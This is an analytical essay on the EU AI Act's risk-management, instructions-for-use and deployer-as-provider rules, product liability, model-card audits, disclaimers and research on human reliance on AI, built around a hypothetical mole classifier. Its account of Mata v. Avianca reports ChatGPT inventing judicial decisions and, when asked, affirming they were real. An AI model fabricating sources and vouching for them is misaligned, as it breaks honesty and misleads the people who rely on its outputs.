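Providers of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse along with those of intended use, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Article 9(5) then lists what they must do about the risks:

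1. Eliminate or reduce them through the system's design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control risks that they cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

EU medical-device law has almost the same list and expressly calls it an order of priority. The AI Act omits that phrase, but the order is implicit because the second step is for risks that remain after the first. So a provider that could feasibly remove a hazard should not be able to warn users about it instead.

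For toenails, the provider might train the software to recognise a nail and withhold a classification. If the software could not do this reliably, it could require the doctor to enter the mole's location and withhold the result if the doctor selects "nail". The sentence in the instructions would address any remaining risk. Withholding the result protects against error with every doctor, including a temporary one who has never opened the manual, whereas the sentence helps only if the doctor has read it and remembers it at the right moment.

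Design measures have drawbacks too. If the nail detector also rejected one ordinary mole in ten, doctors would look for ways around it, and some would stop using a tool that helps their patients. The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". The final wording, "technically feasible", is slightly less strict, but neither version mentions such drawbacks.

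The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares this with the principle from safety regulation that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that view, a provider must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and should not release a system whose remaining risk is still unacceptable. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but the provider must still judge whether, for example, missing one melanoma in ten is acceptable, and any outside assessor then reviews that judgement.

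Article 9(2) requires measures against the risks identified in intended use, but mentions foreseeable misuse only in the step on evaluating risks. A provider could therefore argue that it must study misuse but need not design against it. Article 9(5) makes this argument difficult because it refers to risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of Article 9(2).

### When a deployer becomes the provider

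Deployers can also take on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that uses a letter-summarising tool to rank job applicants must then manage the risks, have the system's conformity assessed and write instructions for use.

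The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, this help includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

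The mole classifier fits these rules badly. It is already high-risk, so the rule on changing the purpose of systems that are not high-risk does not apply. A change that alters the assessed purpose can count as a substantial modification, but the definition requires "a change to an AI system", and a doctor who uses unaltered software on a rash has not changed it. On a literal reading, her clinic has breached its duty to follow the instructions but has not become a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may address such cases.

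The insurer is more likely to become a provider, but in a different way. Pricing life and health insurance for individuals is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If the insurer connects the classifier to its own pricing model and puts the combination into service under its own name, it looks like the provider of a new high-risk system. Having an employee approve each premium would not change this. According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed, although it can help show that a system does only preparatory or narrow procedural work.

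### The argument that a warning shifts responsibility

Providers often rely on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider gave a clear and accurate warning against a certain use.
2. The user received the warning and understood it.
3. The user was able to comply.
4. The user went ahead anyway.
5. A person who knowingly and freely takes a risk is responsible for the harm that results.
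6. Therefore the user is responsible and the provider is not.

This argument has some merit, because the provider is not in the room, while the doctor can see that she is looking at a toenail and can easily stop. If warnings made no difference to responsibility, providers would have less reason to write candid ones, and some might withhold tools that careful doctors use well.

But users often cannot comply. The sample instructions ask for a second doctor to review 20 cleared moles each month, which a one-doctor practice cannot do. An instruction to verify every result is worse. The doctor uses the classifier because she cannot always tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, so she cannot reliably catch its errors. She could comply by referring every patient, but then she would have no use for the classifier.

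The design may also encourage the use that the warning forbids. If the software accepts a photograph of a toenail and displays a green "not suspicious" result, it appears able to assess toenails, despite the warning in the manual. Each time the doctor ignores the warning and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to think it overcautious. This weakens the claim that she took the risk knowingly.

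The objection that misuse is predictable differs from the others because it can succeed even if all five premises are true. Suppose the provider expects three doctors in a hundred to photograph toenails despite the warning. Those doctors may be fully to blame, but the provider still released the tool knowing that this would happen. The doctors' responsibility need not reduce the provider's.

I don't think predictability alone makes a provider responsible for misuse, because people will misuse any product that is used widely enough. Makers of kitchen knives foresee injuries, and few people blame them for each one. But I don't find that defence convincing when the provider could reasonably have prevented the misuse. A knife has to cut to be useful, but a mole classifier can refuse images of toenails and still classify moles just as well.

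The principle in premise 5 is also most plausible when people risk their own safety, but the doctor is risking the patient's. Nothing the provider told the doctor gives the patient a reason to accept the harm, since the patient received no warning and made no choice.

### Three cases in which people did not follow the warnings

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Michigan State Police had used facial recognition to match a blurred image from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph. Their report said in capital letters that the match was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for an arrest, and that further investigation was needed. Detroit police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

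The detective did take a further step. Detroit police showed a set of photographs that included Williams's to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the camera footage but had not seen the theft. Her choice was not an independent check, because a face-matching system looks for people who resemble the person in the image, and a witness who compares photographs with the same image is likely to pick the person the system matched. The warning called for further investigation but did not specify what would count as confirmation. Williams sued, and the case was settled in June 2024 without a ruling on who was responsible. The city paid $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based only on a facial-recognition match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

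Tesla's owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, was for use on highways and limited-access roads by a fully attentive driver. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S on a smaller road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

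Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The claimants replied that the car should not have let him use Autopilot on such a road. American accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

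The jury's split is hard to reconcile with the idea that a warning moves all responsibility to the user. Regulators had also concluded that warnings were not enough. After the US road-safety regulator found that Tesla's existing controls and alerts might not prevent misuse, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add more through a software update.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, lane assistance may be a safety component even if the provider intends it only to improve the driving experience, because unexpected steering could cause a collision. But most of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 9, do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation.

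In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 that cited judicial decisions ChatGPT had invented. At the time, ChatGPT's opening screen carried a warning that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, told the court he had not believed that the website could make up cases. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were.

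In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and a colleague who had signed the brief. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers have a gatekeeping role and must ensure their filings are accurate. An important reason for the penalty was that the lawyers stood by the invented decisions after the airline and the court had questioned them.

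Schwartz could easily have complied, since looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes. The argument for shifting responsibility to the user is therefore stronger here than in the other two cases. But "occasionally incorrect" poorly describes a system that can invent a whole decision, including quotations and a docket number. OpenAI was not a party, so the court did not consider whether the company should have warned users more clearly or designed the product differently. Lawyers have made the same mistake in hundreds of other cases, long after the first one became famous.

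### Warnings under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the recital reproduced by Lexaris, software, including AI systems, is a product however the manufacturer supplies it, while information is not. An error in the mole classifier's manual is therefore not a defective product in itself, but courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions, when deciding whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

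Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* points out that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

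Good instructions can still help the provider. If the provider instructs doctors to use a dermatoscope, and the tool works well when they do, a court may find that the tool was safe enough. The sentence about toenails helps less if the provider could easily have made the tool reject photographs of them.

If a defect in the classifier and a mistake by the doctor together harm a patient, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the provider owes the patient, although the provider may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or clinic under national law. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation. A patient who used the tool at home against a clear warning could therefore receive less, or nothing, but a doctor's decision to ignore the warning would not reduce the patient's compensation.

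Under the directive, courts must also presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A provider that printed a warning where Article 9 of the AI Act required a design change might have to rebut that presumption. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. A person whose life insurance costs more because an insurer misused the classifier would have to rely on other law.

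Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. A mole classifier that goes on sale to private clinics in early 2027 would fall under the new liability rules from the start, but Articles 9 and 13 would apply to it only if its design changed significantly after the high-risk rules take effect.

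### Assistants without a fixed purpose

All of this assumes that the provider can say what the system is for. That is difficult for general-purpose AI systems, which the Act defines as systems built on a general-purpose model and able to serve a variety of purposes. An office worker might use the same assistant to draft a letter, summarise a medical report and rank job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the purpose is harder to discern for agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence.

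Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the provider is responsible for ruling out high-risk uses. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude these uses, they count as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

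This prevents a provider from advertising an assistant for everything and then disclaiming the risky uses in small print. It also blurs the Act's definitions. Article 3 treats foreseeable use outside the intended purpose as misuse, but under the draft, a use can fall within the intended purpose partly because it is foreseeable.

Lawyers disagree on who sets the purpose of such systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose assistant defines its intended purpose, because the user determines the specific use. This describes well how people use assistants, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which refers to the use intended "by the provider".

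CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might then have changed the assistant's purpose and unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system, which Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls a potential "massive time bomb".

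Under the draft guidelines, who counts as the provider depends on whether Microsoft consistently excluded recruitment from the assistant's intended purpose. If it did so in all its material, the employer could become the provider under Article 25 and have to write instructions for a system it did not build. Microsoft might not have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the assistant into a high-risk system. If Microsoft's marketing had shown managers using the assistant to compare candidates, recruitment would be part of the intended purpose, so Microsoft would be the provider of a high-risk system and the employer would be an ordinary deployer.

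The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

Even a final version could not make an open-ended purpose informative. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures suited to that purpose. The mole classifier's provider can count missed melanomas, but a provider whose assistant is for "any professional task" has no comparable figure to report. A doctor who asks that assistant about a mole cannot tell from its stated purpose whether anyone has tested it on moles.

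## Whether the documents are complete, read and acted on

The argument that informed users decide well depends on providers supplying full and truthful information, and on users reading, understanding and acting on it. Researchers know a good deal about what providers write, because anyone can count the entries in a public document, but much less about who reads it. No provider has yet had to follow Article 13, so the evidence comes from documents that providers wrote voluntarily or for other regulators.

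### From model cards to system cards

Much of today's AI documentation descends from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short document called a model card. The card would describe the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results. Their most useful idea was to report results separately for different groups and conditions. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down error rates by age and gender. A reader could look up the error rates for the groups she planned to use the program on, which a single average would not show.

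Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download, adopted the model card format. Sections on bias, risks and limitations remain optional there, and developers often give little detail in them, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The companies that build the most capable models now publish longer documents, usually called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests for deception and biological risks. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act with some independence, and assessed the model's welfare. xAI's document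 for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attacks.

These topics matter most to safety researchers, governments and members of the public who worry that people could misuse a model or lose control of it. A clinic that wants a general assistant to summarise referral letters usually has narrower questions, such as how often the summaries leave out a drug allergy, whether long letters make this worse, and whether last month's update changed anything. No developer can test every such use in advance, so some of these questions will inevitably go unanswered. Developers could at least tell deployers about updates, but Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely revise their documents after major changes to a model.

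Companies also leave out other facts that would matter to any deployer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information. Twelve companies published evaluations of what their main model can do. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat those evaluations, and none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Overlap can inflate a model's score because the model has already seen some of the questions. Four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work.

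However, all 13 disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit. A deployer can therefore easily find out which uses of a model are prohibited, but will struggle to find out how well the model performs the permitted ones. This helps a provider that may later want to argue that the user ignored a warning.

The companies' average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. This exaggerates the decline, because Wan and colleagues made the test harder, with 55 new indicators out of 100 and only 9 unchanged. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so near-complete disclosure is possible for a company that wants it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, also describes uneven progress and adds that developers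 increasingly share information in private, which may help a regulator but doesn't help a clinic choosing an assistant.

Such scores depend heavily on the checklist. Mamirov and colleagues had language models score the documentation of 50 models, and xAI received about 80%. Their framework gives 45% of the marks to severe risks and safety evaluations, which xAI's documents discuss at length. The Transparency Index devotes about a third of its indicators to training data, computing power and other resources, and xAI discloses almost nothing about these. Neither checklist is designed to measure whether a deployer could use the documents to decide when to trust an output.

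### What audits of public model cards find

Estimates of the share of Hugging Face model cards that address a model's limits or risks range from about 4% to 75%, depending on which cards the researchers chose and what they counted.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports some of the lowest rates of completeness. It inspected cards by hand and found that 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, 99% had nothing on uses to avoid, and about 74% had nothing on evaluation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) checked about 98,000 models automatically and found an entry on technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. It recorded no statements of intended use. Other audits found many, so the software almost certainly failed to recognise them, and it may have missed some limitations too.

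Popular models seem much better documented. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found safety-specific information for 75.2% of them, though only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword search of 18 popular cards, 12 of which had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The larger samples may contain many abandoned experiments that nobody meant others to rely on. Among the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found that download counts barely predicted how thorough the documentation was, and that who had developed the model mattered more.

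Keyword searches also make the cards look more informative than they are. Chae and colleagues point out that many safety sections consist of statements such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when it failed. A search counts these statements as safety information, although they give a deployer nothing to act on. Mamirov and colleagues addressed this in a separate review of 100 cards by distinguishing detailed entries from mere mentions. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

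They also found that developers put information about usage under 97 different headings. A company comparing two models for a mole classifier might find the same fact under different headings, or miss it in one model's documentation.

### What the public summaries of medical devices leave out

Medical devices should be a stronger test because a regulator has reviewed them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the public evidence summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

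| What a clinic might want to know | Share of summaries that reported it |
|---|---|
| How many people or cases the test included | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases detected) | 24.0% |
| Specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) | 22.0% |
| How many sites took part in the test | 18.4% |
| Whether performance differed between groups, such as men and women | 8.7% |
| How often a positive result is right | 6.2% |
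| Potential risks to health | 6.1% |
| Demographic characteristics of the people tested | 4.5% |

These summaries are often what a clinic can read before it buys. They are not the instructions for use, and a manufacturer may give its customers more information. In the summaries that reported the size of the test, it ranged from 5 to 374,160 participants.

Newer summaries are more complete in some respects and less in others. Of the devices cleared since 2021, 19.3% came with a bias assessment, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. The share with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

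Similar gaps exist outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 products approved in Japan. None came with complete information on the ethnicity or nationality, sex and age of the patients used to test the software on its own, and 16 came with only the number of cases in those tests.

One of the Japanese products, which detects lung nodules, does have an unusually useful entry. The manufacturer reported results separately for four makes of scanner. The software found between 65% and 69% of nodules on each, but it raised 1.3 false alarms per patient on Canon scanners and 2.9 on Siemens scanners. A hospital can therefore use the entry to estimate how many false alarms to expect on its own scanner.

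Regulation probably prompts some disclosure. Companies can sell devices for animals without FDA approval, and *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* found that only 36.8% of companies selling AI for veterinary imaging published specific accuracy figures. The share was 2.1% among companies selling generative tools and tools that listen to consultations.

Better writing would not fill every gap in the documents, because some of the missing information does not exist. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. As its title indicates, almost none had been studied to see whether patients fared better, so most manufacturers had no such results to report.

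### Whether anyone reads them

No researchers seem to have given real deployers the real instructions for an AI system they were about to use, then measured what they read, what they remembered and whether their decisions improved. The case for instructions therefore lacks important evidence.

The closest evidence concerns whether people could find information in such a document. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, condensed the items in Article 13 into 12 section headings and showed them to 812 healthcare managers, health professionals, IT workers and patients in Europe. Each participant saw two questions a user might have, such as which types of patient were underrepresented in testing, and chose the section they thought most likely to contain the answer.

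The groups had different priorities, and some of the information was hard to find. For example, information about underrepresented patients could reasonably be under "performance with specific (groups of) persons" or under the data sets used for training and testing. A doctor who looks in one place and finds nothing may conclude that the tool has no weakness with these patients.

Spagnolli and colleagues tested only the headings, so participants did not have to understand an actual entry. They also excluded anyone who could not say what instructions for use were after reading a short description of them. Busy staff at a clinic would probably do worse. The only comparable work they knew of tested full documents, but with groups of 21 and 15 people.

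Clinicians may not have time to use the documents. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European clinical network, reports a lack of time, structured training and relevant information from manufacturers, and says hospitals do not yet use model cards widely. Hospitals could make up for poor documents by testing tools themselves, but many do not. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy. In another, 70.7% of the hospitals that had adopted AI assessed it for accuracy and 56.9% for bias.

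Some research on labels measures trust instead of decisions. *From assistance to autonomy* describes findings presented at an FDA-backed meeting in January 2026 about AI devices for the heart. Telling patients about regulatory approval, the device's performance, oversight by their doctors and the benefits of AI raised their trust by 14% to 19% and their willingness to use the devices by 13% to 18%. This is unsurprising, because most of the information is reassuring. To find out whether the label helped, researchers would also have to show patients a label for a poor device and see whether trust fell.

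### What people do with a stated accuracy

A single accuracy figure affects whether people follow a model's predictions. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large online experiments in which participants made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then revise their own. Participants switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. The effect shrank once participants had seen how often the model was right.

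This suggests that a figure in the instructions matters most at the start. For the mole classifier, experience may be a poor substitute for that figure, because missed melanomas are rare and discovered late. A doctor who saw the tool correctly clear a hundred harmless moles would think well of it but learn little about how often it misses melanomas.

People also fail to act on figures they are given. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the stated figure held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by copying every answer. The experiment shows that people can know that a system is usually right, do badly on their own, and still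 reject much of its help. It does not show what effect the figure had, because there was no group without it.

Even a doctor who drew the right conclusion from a high figure would follow the classifier more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is even vaguer because it contains no figure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one on 400 people recruited online. They answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information" and adapt it to the problem at hand.

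The results below cover only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the estimates, "followed" means the participant moved more than halfway towards the AI's number.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Estimates: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% |
| Estimates: followed unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% |

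On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. The ratio of the rate at which they followed helpful advice to the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase. On the estimates, people followed both kinds of advice less by similar amounts, and the ratio hardly changed. One possible reason is that participants who took the disclaimer seriously could check an argument about logic but could not count hidden beans.

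The good result is encouraging but fragile, because it was one of 36 comparisons between the advice formats and plain advice, each person answered only two logic questions, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. A doctor who sees the same sentence under every result for a year may be more likely to ignore it than someone who sees it four times in ten minutes.

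Chatbots have largely stopped attaching medical warnings to their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, including 500 of skin conditions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to about 1% for 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 on the images. The researchers searched for typical phrases, so they could have missed disclaimers with unusual wording, and they did not count permanent notices elsewhere on the screen.

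This decline in warnings does little harm if people had already stopped noticing them. But someone who photographs a mole at home and gets a confident answer may now see no suggestion to ask a doctor, and that suggestion is more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

### Why it helps to name the cases

A general warning is weak because it applies equally to every output. In the sample test of the mole classifier, the tool was right about 3,220 moles and wrong about 780. Suppose the instructions warn only that the tool can make mistakes, and a cautious doctor disregards 400 results in response. If she can't tell which ones to doubt, she will on average disregard 322 right results and 78 wrong ones, and so still follow 90% of each kind.

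Now suppose 400 of the photographs were out of focus and the tool was wrong about half of those. If the instructions tell her to disregard results from blurred photographs, she will again disregard 400 results, but 200 of them will be wrong. She still follows 94% of the right results, but only 74% of the wrong ones. Both warnings make her equally cautious, but the second directs her caution to the cases where the tool is most likely to fail.

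A doctor can act on a warning about certain cases only if she can recognise them before she knows the diagnosis. She can see that a photograph is blurred or that a mole is under a toenail. A warning that the tool misses melanomas without dark pigment is harder to use, because she does not yet know which moles are melanomas. The provider could instead tell her not to rely on a "not suspicious" result for a pink or skin-coloured mole. She could follow that instruction, although it would also cover many harmless moles.

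In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong had 225 people spot fake reviews and classify satellite images and birds with help from an AI. Some participants received descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. A provider that lists only a tool's weaknesses may therefore discourage doctors from using it where it does better than they would.

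Practice may help people in ways that reading does not. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to find kinds of case in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and described each kind in plain language. Participants then practised on examples and received feedback. Everyone had first seen a card describing the AI and its performance on broad categories, so the experiment compared training with something close to a short model card.

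This training raised accuracy by about 5% compared with the card alone when people looked for traffic lights in blurred images, and it did not slow them down. It did not clearly help with multiple-choice questions covering many subjects. Participants who were shown advice on when to trust the AI, without training beforehand, did worse and took longer.

For the mole classifier, such training might mean that a doctor spends half an hour with 30 old photographs, including several the tool got wrong, before using the tool on patients. The clinic would have to repeat the training when the provider retrains the tool, because the new version may fail on different moles. Neither experiment followed people for months or tested doctors with patients in front of them.

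## How reliance forms and how to tell whether it is appropriate

Most users never get this kind of training. They decide how far to rely on an AI system based on their own experience with it, their colleagues' opinions of it and how convincing its outputs sound. These are reasonable guides when nobody can follow the steps from input to output, but a convincing output from a well-regarded system can still be wrong.

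### Experience and reputation

Lee and See write that trust in a machine can rest on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A doctor who cannot follow the mole classifier's calculations can base trust on little except its performance and its purpose. Purpose can matter a lot at first. In one experiment Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. The intended-purpose entry in the instructions may have a similar effect on a doctor who has not yet seen the classifier work.

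Experience then changes her opinion, but doesn't always make it more accurate. People usually have to rely on a system to find out how good it is. Lee and See describe a resulting loop in which people use a trusted system more and check it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. If they distrust a system, they stop using it and may never notice that it has improved. Two doctors with slightly different first impressions of the same classifier could therefore end up relying on it to very different degrees.

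Faults that people notice reduce their trust, but not in proportion to the size of the fault. In the experiments Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A doctor may similarly lose less trust in a classifier that always fails on blurred photographs than in one that sometimes fails on sharp ones for no visible reason. Trust also held up better when a system started out reliable and got worse than when it started out unreliable and improved.

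Reputation can outweigh what people see for themselves. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but in one experiment, gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. People also trust members of a category, such as engineers, because of the training and regulation that come with the title. A doctor might trust the classifier because a regulator cleared it or her hospital bought it, although she can't tell from either fact how many melanomas it misses.

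### Fluency, agreement and the cost of checking

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) draws on earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an advisor argued for right or wrong answers in conversation with participants. Those it persuaded most easily tended to score low on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The evidence that a questionnaire can identify persuadable people is still thin, because the overall score reliably predicted persuasion in only one of three experiments and in the pooled results.

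Advice can also discourage people from admitting they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. In a clinic, "I don't know" is often a good answer, because the doctor then refers the patient to a dermatologist.

Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Agreement is good evidence that a diagnosis is correct if the doctor and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. But if both struggle with melanomas that lack dark pigment, they may miss the same one, and the classifier's agreement will make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

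Workload makes errors harder to catch. In the studies Lee and See review, people who only monitored automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks detected far fewer. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern, even when faults were rare. Doing the task by hand for ten minutes substantially improved people's detection of later failures, which suggests that doctors might benefit from regularly assessing some moles without the classifier.

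Relying on an AI output without checking it can be reasonable, because checking takes time. Suppose a doctor's careful second look takes five minutes per mole and catches one error in every 200 moles. She then spends almost 17 hours for each error she catches. That may be worthwhile if the error is a missed melanoma, but not if it is an unneeded referral.

### When deference becomes a bias

People show automation bias when they give an output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Lee and See write that this can happen when a highly reliable system makes other information seem redundant. For example, a doctor who sees "not suspicious" might stop asking whether the mole has changed recently.

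Following a wrong output does not by itself prove that someone is biased. If a classifier is usually right and a doctor has no other useful information, following it is her best choice, even though she will sometimes be wrong. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that she had evidence against the output, or could easily have obtained it, and gave it too little weight.

Clinics may not be able to identify the doctors most at risk of overreliance by asking how much they trust machines. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's performance, though they say this needs more research.

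The opposite bias also exists. In another experiment, researchers modelled automation on the participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. A doctor who dismisses the classifier may therefore be overestimating herself rather than underestimating the tool.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's remedy is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Trust also needs enough resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's capability. The mole classifier catches 90% of melanomas in sharp photographs and 71% in blurred ones. If half of a doctor's photographs were blurred and she expected it to catch about 80% of melanomas in either kind, she would be right on average but would trust it too little on the sharp ones and too much on the blurred ones.

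Trust should also be specific to a part of the system and a point in time. In the experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A doctor could likewise trust the classifier's check for blur but not its classification, and she should reconsider both judgments when the provider retrains the tool each January.

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not enable a user to identify which results are wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones. If all the errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to always follow either the user's judgment or the AI's, whichever was better on average. Users can do better only if something distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones.

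### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

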